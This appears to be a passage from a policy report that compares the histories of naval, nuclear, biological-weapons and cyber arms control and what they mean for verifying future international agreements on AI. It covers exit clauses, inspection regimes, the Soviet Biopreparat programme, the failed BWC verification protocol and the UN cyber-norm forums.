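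Any of the five parties to the Washington treaty could, with two years' notice, end it for all of them after 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Secretary of State Cordell Hull expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*). A telegram in U.S. State Department records advised against publicly punishing Japan for something "she has a legal right to do". Its author thought Japan had acted illegally by violating a separate treaty on China.

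The London limits expired on the same day as the Washington ones. Their parties had promised to meet in 1935 to write a replacement, but Japan walked out of that conference in January 1936. In November 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns.

### From satellites to inspectors

The first American-Soviet limits, in 1972, covered what satellites could see. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could see silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries went on to fit more missiles with several warheads each. This verification gap helped shift the buildup from launchers to warheads, because the negotiators had limited only what they could count.

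The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that if one country could shoot down most of the other's missiles, the other would build more to get through. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal.

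New START, which entered into force in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. Each could deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers and have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the 800 limit was meant to prevent breakout, since a country with many spare launchers could expand quickly. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, and short-range nuclear weapons did not count.

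Verification under New START combined several kinds of information:

1. Twice a year each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. Each item had its own identification number.
2. Between lists, each country notified the other when it moved, converted or destroyed an item, so the list stayed current.
3. Up to eighteen times a year, inspectors could visit a base at short notice. They chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so that the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead to hide its design.
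4. Each country used satellites to look for anything missing from the list, and the two exchanged some data from missile test flights.

A false entry was therefore risky, because the other country might choose to inspect that missile. The covers also eased the transparency-security trade-off by letting inspectors count the warheads but learn little else about them.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the verification systems used for INF, START and its successor New START, and considers how similar methods might work for AI. The treaties ended even though their verification worked well.

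### Why the nuclear treaties ended

A party could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. He did not accuse Russia of cheating, but argued that the treaty kept the United States from developing defences against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The treaty ended in June 2002, and a day later Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear cuts that had never entered into force.

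The INF Treaty ended in August 2019 in a dispute over compliance. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a banned cruise missile. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could themselves fire banned missiles. Inspections had ended in 2001, so the American case relied on intelligence that outsiders could not fully examine. President Trump also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the missiles it banned. If the American account is correct, the United States detected a violation, but the two governments did not agree on a remedy.

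New START broke down in stages. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation over Ukraine. *Russia cannot ignore NATO nuclear capability, Putin says* (Associated Press, 2023) reported that he also cited the nuclear forces of NATO as a whole to justify the suspension. He wanted future talks to include Britain and France. In March 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that Russia had stopped sharing data on its forces. The United States responded in kind.

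Even so, Russia largely stayed within the limits. American reports found no large-scale activity above them, though one concluded that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits informally for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

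American officials said they wanted a better treaty. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, wanted limits on all Russian nuclear weapons and on China's growing arsenal. New START had left out Russia's short-range weapons, and DiNanno called the resulting imbalance an "intolerable disadvantage". He also told a UN conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL.

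A Russian envoy gave a different reason in *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said Washington wanted to be free to use its reserve nuclear capacity. The two explanations are compatible. DiNanno himself said the United States could draw on that reserve if the president ordered it.

### What has restrained the arsenals since February 2026

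The clearest remaining restraint is a conditional promise from Russia. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to New START's main limits only as long as the United States did. Negotiators had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding shortly before the treaty expired, but American officials did not confirm it. In November the Sputnik report *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) carried a declaration by Russia and its allies regretting that nobody had put Putin's proposal into effect.

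Practical obstacles probably matter as much. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea, and both countries could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers. If both deployed as many weapons as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

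But each submarine would have to return to port to take on more warheads, which would spread the work over many months. Filling every missile on a submarine would also leave commanders fewer options for a limited strike. Bombers can be loaded faster, within days or weeks, but keeping live weapons on them raises the risk of accidents and terrorist attacks. The American programme to replace ageing nuclear forces is already behind schedule and short of staff.

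Decisions made under the treaty also still limit the American fleet. To comply, the navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine. Congress provided $62 million to start reopening them from March 2026, but Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, counted only 20 working tubes per submarine in October. The next class will have 16. Howard, a naval officer who sees this as a weakness, notes that the design fixes that number for decades.

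Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but inspectors can no longer verify how many warheads are on a missile, so each government has more reason to assume the worst.

Diplomacy has moved slowly. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the US and Russian governments were not discussing a replacement (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September, the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

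Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no specific reductions in their declaration.

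### Why verification could not prevent exit

Even if inspectors can establish whether a country is complying today, its government may not want the same agreement ten years later. Japan's aims in Asia changed, American leaders came to want missile defences, and China's build-up made a two-country limit look less attractive in Washington. An exit clause lets a government leave lawfully when its interests change.

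Governments insist on these clauses because they cannot foresee what they will need. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties including the Washington, START and ABM treaties before recommending exit terms for an AI agreement. The treaties mainly set rules for a party that wanted to leave early, and none stated what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. If negotiators left these clauses out, some governments would refuse to join, and others might break the treaty when it became inconvenient.

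A notice period can still reduce the danger if it gives others time to respond. Japan's two years' notice was a serious warning because a battleship took longer than that to build. The six months' notice required by the ABM Treaty was also adequate because the United States was still years away from a large missile defence. Six months' notice would give little protection against a weapon that a country could deploy in weeks.

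### Did the treaties succeed by buying time?

One could argue that these treaties do not belong in a study of failure, because they were temporary bargains, and a temporary bargain has succeeded if it holds until its final date. The limits they demonstrably achieved give this argument considerable support. The naval powers largely stopped building battleships for fifteen years, and in 1930 they agreed to retire nine more. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Even the Russian foreign ministry, in a statement quoted by BusinessDay, credited New START with curbing an arms race and enabling large reductions.

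It is harder to say how much of this the treaties caused. Battleships were so expensive that the naval powers might have built fewer anyway, and some of the money they saved went into cruisers. The case that New START had an effect is stronger. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries planned their new nuclear forces on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits, so the treaty affected their planning as well as the number of weapons they deployed.

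Gaining that time also had drawbacks, and governments did not always use it well. The promise on Pacific bases kept the United States from strengthening the Philippines and Guam until the end of 1936, and Japan attacked both in 1941. The parties to New START knew from 2021 exactly when it would end but had no successor ready. The objection is right that expiry alone is not failure, but both sets of limits failed when governments had to replace them.

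Replacing New START may be harder than negotiating it was, because the United States now wants China included. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). A fixed ratio would require China to accept permanent inferiority, which Japan refused to do in 1934. An equal upper limit, which Japan wanted for navies, would either let China expand its arsenal several times over or require the United States and Russia to give up most of their warheads.

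## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has outlasted all the naval and nuclear limits described above, although its parties have never had a way to check on one another. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. By May 2025 it had 189 parties, all of which had promised never to make or keep biological weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the original parties, broke that promise on an enormous scale until it dissolved. Governments have tried twice to add verification. The first attempt collapsed in 2001, and the second reached its last scheduled week in December 2026.

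### A test of purpose

The convention's first article bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, along with weapons and equipment for delivering them. It doesn't list forbidden germs. A vaccine company may therefore grow anthrax bacteria, but an army that grows them for a bomb breaks the treaty. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion.

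The negotiators had good reasons for choosing a test of purpose. A ban on possession would have held back medicine, because researchers often need the organisms that cause a disease to develop vaccines against it. A list would also have gone out of date, whereas a test of purpose covers organisms created since 1972. The drawback is that finding anthrax in a freezer is not enough to establish a violation. An inspector would also have to judge the quantity, the equipment around it and her hosts' explanation. The American consultants of 1946 had hoped to avoid such judgements about intentions by putting atomic plants under international ownership.

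Measuring quantities is also less useful for biological agents than for uranium. Nuclear inspectors can compare the amount of material that enters a plant with the amount that leaves it. Living organisms reproduce and die, which makes such comparisons unreliable, according to *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), a report by the analyst Richard Guthrie. A country could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards from a single vial.

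### Why the treaty had no inspectors

In the late 1960s, governments were discussing chemical and biological weapons together and making no progress, partly because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first. President Nixon made that easier in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and thought a country with nuclear weapons did not need them.

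The United States therefore thought it had little to lose from a ban without inspections. It had already given up its biological weapons, and American officials thought a country that cheated would gain little. A British draft of 1969 would at least have had the UN investigate claims that a country had used biological weapons. The Soviet government accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971, but the text it then negotiated with the United States left out those investigations. A party that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

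If Western governments had insisted on inspectors in 1971, they would probably have gotten no treaty. But accepting a treaty without inspectors made sense only if no government wanted biological weapons badly enough to cheat.

### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. It became the core of the secret weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues estimate that it employed more than 50,000 people. Its workers produced enormous quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. The civilian cover was plausible because real vaccine plants use much of the same equipment.

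Other governments had a strong clue early on. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government challenged that account in 1980 but could not send inspectors, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible.

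Meselson finally led a team to the city in 1992. It mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged that year that the military was responsible. A small team with a right of entry could have collected the decisive evidence, the victims' addresses and a weather record, in 1979.

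Proof of the wider programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans were cheating too. The lack of inspections helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons, and it also left Soviet scientists with no good evidence that the American ones were gone.

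Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in April 1992, about seventeen years after the treaty entered into force. Governments still disagree about whether it ended. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits soon stopped amid arguments over access to Russian military laboratories. Since 2021 the American government has publicly assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

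The convention may still have done some good. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty a major part of the credit. Some of the credit probably also belongs to the weapons' defects, which had helped persuade Nixon to give them up before the treaty existed.

### The attempt at repair, 1991 to 2001

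As the Cold War ended, the parties became more willing to consider verification. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, VEREX, to study the scientific and technical options. In September 1993 the group reported on 21 possible measures, some to be carried out on site and others from a distance, and concluded that some would strengthen the convention. CBW Events notes that the parties have not examined the technical side of verification thoroughly since.

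A second body, the Ad Hoc Group, began meeting in 1995 to write a protocol, an additional binding agreement that parties to the convention could join. By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. The protocol would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors.

Each country would first have declared, every year, the activities and sites most relevant to the ban, including biodefence programmes, laboratories with the highest level of containment, vaccine plants and some other sites that handled dangerous organisms. Many ordinary biotechnology sites would have had nothing to declare.

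Inspectors would then have visited a random selection of the declared sites, to encourage countries to declare accurately. The host country would have decided how much the inspectors could see. If a declaration raised a specific doubt, other countries could have asked for an explanation, and a further visit might have followed.

The strongest measure was an investigation, which a country could have requested if it believed another had broken the ban. Investigators could have visited the site of an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak, such as the one in Sverdlovsk. They could also have visited a suspected facility, even an undeclared one, if a majority of the new organisation's executive council approved.

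### The American rejection and the replies to it

On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. One reason was that countries could still cheat without being caught. Wasil and colleagues cite his warning that a country could hide a large weapons effort at sites it did not have to declare.

He also argued that visits would harm honest participants. American drug companies feared for their trade secrets, and the government did not want foreigners to learn about weaknesses in its defences against biological attack. It also worried that the protocol would undermine its controls on exports of biological equipment.

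An American experiment from the same period supports the first objection. In a project code-named Bacchus, a Defense Department agency built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to learn whether anyone would notice. The plant made harmless substitutes for anthrax. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001, along with other secret biodefence work. Other countries might have mistaken some of this work for a weapons programme, which helps explain why Washington was sensitive about declarations.

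The protocol's defenders replied that its checks would have made cheating harder, even though nobody expected visits to find every hidden laboratory. A country that cheated would have had to declare a plant and risk a visit, or hide it and risk an investigation. To protect companies, hosts could have covered equipment and limited what inspectors saw, as they already did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that American negotiators had helped to weaken the measures they now dismissed as too weak.

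UN inspections in Iraq during the 1990s gave the defenders some evidence. Inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons. Inspectors could therefore expose a programme by examining its supplies, even though they could not count the germs. But these inspectors had sweeping powers that Iraq had accepted after losing a war, and the protocol offered no comparable powers.

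The two main American objections called for opposite remedies. Broader access would have caught more cheats but exposed more secrets, the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The defenders had the better case on trade secrets, because chemical inspections offered a working precedent. Their case on detection was weaker, because nobody could say how much cheating the visits would deter, and a violator that passed a few could have cited the results as proof of innocence.

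The American decision stopped the talks because the group worked by consensus. CBW Events reports that several delegations wanted to carry on. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference then under way adjourned for a year. The other governments did not take the draft to a new forum, perhaps because a protocol that did not cover the world's largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less to them.

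### The working group since 2022

The convention's meetings did not seriously return to verification for two decades. In the meantime the parties relied mainly on the confidence-building measures they had introduced in 1987, which are annual reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and biodefence. A record 117 countries had filed a report for 2025 by early December of that year, but more than a third of the parties had not. No international body checks the reports.

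A review conference in 2022 set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven topics. The conference also asked for plans for two new bodies, one to promote international cooperation in peaceful biology and one to advise on new science. Delegates have since linked the two politically, so neither is likely to be approved without the other.

This group also decides by consensus. In December 2024 it was close to calling a special conference to establish the two bodies, but Russia objected, citing an interpretation of the group's mandate that the supporters did not share. Russia also blocked substantive discussion at the parties' annual meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025 by disputing how observers could take part. Iran has objected more on substance. It wants all seven topics treated equally, and it used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the last two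 review conferences.

The oldest dispute is over trade. The convention promises its parties the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries say that sanctions and refusals of export licences break this promise, while exporting countries want to decide for themselves what might help a weapons programme. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that the two sides were still far from agreement in August 2026.

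The group's chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, tried to prevent obstruction in December 2025 by refusing any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto", he told the delegates. After five days they had reached only page 21 of his 29-page draft. Russia spoke more often than anyone else, and CBW Events could not tell whether the Russian diplomats were drafting carefully or stalling.

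CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes modest progress in February. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August. One remaining question was whether future verification arrangements could be "legally binding". The United States had raised doubts about that phrase, whereas China had called in November 2025 for a binding protocol with verification.

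Even full agreement on the draft would not bring inspectors soon. The draft would create another working group, open to all parties, to study verification for about 20 days a year. CBW Events sketches a timetable in which serious negotiations would begin only after the review conference due in 2032.

Failure could set the parties back much further. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to talk about working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead, which would be forum shopping. That treaty bans using biological weapons but not making or keeping them, so it could support investigations of alleged attacks but would help little against a secret weapons programme like Biopreparat.

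The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to agree on their recommendations that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt them.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, during these talks, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw a political opening, because American officials had shown little enthusiasm for binding verification for decades.

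The administration did not explain how the system would work. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that no fact sheet followed the speech and that the United States submitted no working paper to the December meetings. American officials instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, with a flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), that listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question.

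Thomas DiNanno of the State Department gave the main speech. He suggested that AI could help countries complete their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI. According to The Trench, the speakers then avoided questions about how anyone would show that such a system worked.

CBW Events asked whether governments would train a shared system on classified information, which might then leak. It also doubted that they would trust a system whose conclusions nobody could explain. More basically, AI can analyse only the information it has. It might find suspicious patterns in purchases or publications, but it could not get an inspector into a closed military laboratory, and governments had been fighting over that kind of access since the 1990s. Fluegel found both enthusiasm and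 scepticism among experts, but none expected AI to solve the verification problem alone.

The proposal seems to have faded. CBW Events' reports on the August 2026 session mention the American doubts about the words "legally binding" but no discussion of an AI verification system.

### What AI has in common with biology

AI shares some of the features that made the biological ban hard to verify. A small team can adapt or misuse an existing AI model in an ordinary office, much as the Bacchus team made bacteria in a small plant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters. The private companies that lead the field have trade secrets to protect, so they would probably object to inspections as industry did in 2001.

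Knowledge of AI also spreads easily, through published research and people who change jobs. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough storage can copy them. A model's purpose is as hard to judge as a laboratory's.

AI differs from biological weapons mainly in how developers create the most capable models. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a town, so a government would find it much harder to hide a training site than a fermenter. An agreement could also limit the computing power used in a training run, which inspectors could in principle measure without judging anyone's purpose. Such a limit would be closer to the 1922 limits on battleship tonnage than to the biological ban, since biology has no comparably scarce ingredient.

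This advantage applies to training large models and is much smaller for running or modifying finished ones. It would also shrink if developers learned to reach the same capabilities with fewer chips. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, while experts have no accepted way to examine an AI system and determine whether it will cause harm. The biological case is therefore a better guide to agreements about what people may do with AI than to agreements about who may train the largest models.

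## Cyber norms at the United Nations: agreed rules, rival forums and little enforcement

No treaty bans cyber operations, in which one country spies on, disrupts or damages another country's computer systems. Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a ban, because an attack program fits on a laptop. Governments have instead negotiated at the United Nations over how they should behave. They agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015, split the talks between two rival forums in 2018, and opened a single permanent body in 2026. Governments have repeatedly accused one another of operations that the norms were meant to discourage, and the accused have faced few consequences.

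### The expert groups, 1998 to 2015

Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998. It has long wanted a treaty on what it calls information security, a term that can cover political content as well as attacks on computers. Western governments suspected that such a treaty would give censorship a legal basis and argued that existing international law was enough.

The Assembly handed the problem to Groups of Governmental Experts, small committees that met in private and worked by consensus. The first, with 15 countries, began in 2004 and produced no agreed report. Later groups did better. UNIDIR's *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, counts agreed reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. (ICTs are information and communications technologies, the UN's usual term for anything digital.)

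In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computers. This made it hard for any government in the group to claim that no law covered cyberspace until new rules were written. They did not settle how the law applied, and that question later divided them.

### What the eleven norms ask for

The 2015 group had members from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Its best-known norm concerns critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its service to the public.

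Another norm protects computer emergency response teams, the specialists who help organisations recover from attacks. States should not harm another country's team or use their own to attack anyone. Armies have a similar rule for ambulances, which they may not shoot at or use to carry troops.

Other norms cover what states should do. A state should respond if another asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, or asks it to stop an attack coming from its territory. UNIDIR's *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure* (2021) recommends that states first define clearly which infrastructure they consider critical. Under another norm, states should encourage people to report software flaws so that others can fix them. This is awkward for governments whose intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so they can exploit them.

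The United States had promoted several of these norms, and CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015) credits it with getting its preferred rules on infrastructure and emergency teams into the GGE's report. The General Assembly then called on all UN members to be guided by that report.

The wording lets a government defend itself by saying that it did not intend the damage, did not know about the hackers, or acted lawfully. The report adds that norms do not restrict anything international law otherwise allows, so whether an attack on a power station breaks the infrastructure norm depends on what the law permits.

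### Why the 2017 group failed

The next group had 25 members and tried to answer that question. It failed in June 2017 over a single paragraph of the draft, according to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law. The paragraph dealt with three bodies of law:

- **Self-defence.** Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force if it suffers an armed attack. Western governments wanted the report to confirm that this right covers cyber attacks that are serious enough. Cuba objected that the draft treated malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack.
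- **Countermeasures.** A state may respond to an unlawful act with a step that would otherwise be unlawful, such as hacking the server behind an operation, to make the offender stop. Cuba thought this would encourage countries to act alone instead of settling disputes through international bodies.
- **International humanitarian law.** These are the laws of war, which protect civilians and limit what armies may attack. Cuba said that applying them would legitimise military action in cyberspace.

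Cuba was the only objector to publish its reasons. CCDCOE's *Back to Square One*, from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists Russia and China as opponents too. The Cipher Brief reports that both feared the United States would use the text to justify retaliation. It also reports that Chinese officials said privately that China was behind the United States in cyber capabilities and did not want to commit itself yet.

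In a statement on the last day, *Explanation of Position* (2017), the American expert Michele Markoff concluded that the objectors believed their states were free to act in cyberspace without limits. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) makes the legal case against the objectors. The laws of war apply to any armed conflict, whoever started it, so accepting that they cover cyber operations does not make a war lawful.

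That reply is convincing on the law but less so on the politics. A country with little forensic skill cannot check a stronger country's claim about who was behind a cyberattack, so it has reason to worry about a text that confirms the stronger country's right to hit back. Just Security concedes that this worry may have influenced Cuba but calls it irrelevant to whether the rights exist. The worry still mattered for whether Cuba would agree to the report.

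CFR's *The Year in Review* (2017) describes two competing accounts of the failure. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95% of the text when Cuba wrecked the deal at the last moment. In the other, the two sides were too far apart to agree. The group's German chairman, Karsten Geier, gave some support to both accounts when he briefed a General Assembly committee that October. He had kept negotiating for weeks after the final session, and the overwhelming majority of experts, but not all, accepted his terms for another attempt. He also called the divisions "real, deeply held and worrisome" (United Nations, *First Committee 19th meeting*, 2017).

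The group had also drafted practical advice that few members disputed, including procedures for notifying another state of an attack and asking it for help. Because the experts needed consensus on the whole report, they lost that advice along with the paragraph on law.

### Two forums for one subject

Geier had listed several ways to continue, including another expert group or a working group open to every country. In December 2018 the General Assembly approved both. Russia sponsored the open group and the United States sponsored the expert group, each with many supporters.

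| | Open-ended working group | New expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Russia | United States |
| Vote in the General Assembly | 119 to 46, with 14 abstentions | 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions |
| Members | Any UN member state | 25 states |
| Starting point | A reworded list of rules, with room to add or change some | The agreed reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015 |
| Decisions | By consensus | By consensus |
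| Agreed report | March 2021 | May 2021 |

Both sides were forum shopping. Russia gained a forum where it could present itself as the champion of countries that had never had a seat. Its resolution also took a sentence from the 2015 report saying that accusations against states should be substantiated and put it in the list of rules. The United States kept a small group of specialists tied to texts it liked. Its resolution also asked the experts' governments to submit their own views on international law, which the UN could publish without consensus.

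Many governments voted for both resolutions. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 must have backed both. This made sense for a small country, because the open group gave it a voice and the expert group did it no harm. Cuban diplomats promised full cooperation in *73 UNGA* (2019), a statement to the open group's first meeting.

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty had changed forums in 2013 to escape a veto. The cyber powers changed who took part in the talks but kept the consensus rule, so any participant in either group could still have blocked its report.

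The open group and the expert group both mostly reaffirmed what states had accepted in 2015, including the eleven norms, and put their disagreements in separate documents. The open group's chairman moved contested proposals into a summary under his own name. The expert group left national views on international law, including Australia's, to a separate volume. The experts finally mentioned international humanitarian law by name, but they addressed Cuba's 2017 complaint by adding that doing so did not legitimise conflict.

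The rivalry probably helped too. Neither Moscow nor Washington wanted its own forum to be the one that failed. All 25 countries in the expert group could also attend the open group, so a country that blocked one report risked having the other blocked in retaliation.

### The 2025 report and the Global Mechanism

Before either group had finished, the General Assembly approved another Russian proposal, for a second open-ended group to run from 2021 to 2025. France and Egypt led a competing plan for a permanent programme of action focused on carrying out the existing norms. By 2025 few delegations wanted to pay for two sets of meetings again, and on 11 July the second group agreed to create one permanent body.

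The working group's members reached agreement mainly by removing text. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025) compares successive drafts. Russia, Cuba and Iran succeeded in deleting a sentence on when a cyber operation might count as a use of force. Russia and Iran blocked a checklist of practical steps for applying the norms, which the group put off for more discussion. The final text does not mention international humanitarian law, which the experts had mentioned in 2021.

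The United States opposed a proposed sub-group on international law because some states had said they would use it to promote a binding treaty. Russia and the African and Arab groups had wanted the sub-group. The final report leaves open the possibility of new binding obligations but sets up no body to write them.

Delegates disagreed even about the name. France wanted it to mention responsible state behaviour, while Russia and Iran preferred the older wording about security. They settled on a 25-word title that mentions both international security and responsible state behaviour. Most people shorten it to the Global Mechanism.

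The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles, with a plenary meeting in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Two thematic groups are supposed to do more technical work, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build up their defences. States no longer have to spend each session arguing about what will replace the current forum, but they have also lost the deadline that, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), forced earlier groups to agree.

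The first results have been organisational. In March 2026 delegates spent much of their opening session on who should appoint the leaders of the thematic groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, wanted to choose them after consultations, while Russia, Iran and China wanted a decision by consensus (Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*). By July she had named Australia and Egypt to lead one group and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the other. The July plenary adopted its own agenda and the one for 2027, but no new rules.

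States could also veto outside organisations' attendance without giving a reason, and they kept out 50 of the 92 that applied. EU Cyber Direct points out that many of those excluded run networks or respond to attacks, so the diplomats lost access to people who understood the technology.

The old argument about a treaty continued at the July meeting, where the Russian delegation again pressed for binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The thematic groups were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. López also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, so she has a chance to keep the two sets of talks from duplicating each other.

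### The two cybercrime conventions

The same rivals did negotiate binding treaties on crime. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, and help one another obtain electronic evidence. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States and Japan. A country outside the Council can join only if the existing parties agree to invite it.

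Russia belonged to the Council until 2022 but never joined the convention. It objected to an article that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another if the person entitled to release the data agrees. Russian officials saw this as a violation of sovereignty. Several large developing countries were also reluctant to join a treaty they had not helped to write.

In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for Russia's proposal to start work on a UN convention. The United States and the European Union opposed the idea but took part in the talks. They had a strong reason to stay, because a two-thirds majority could decide points on which consensus failed. In August 2024 Iran tried to remove human rights safeguards and lost the votes.

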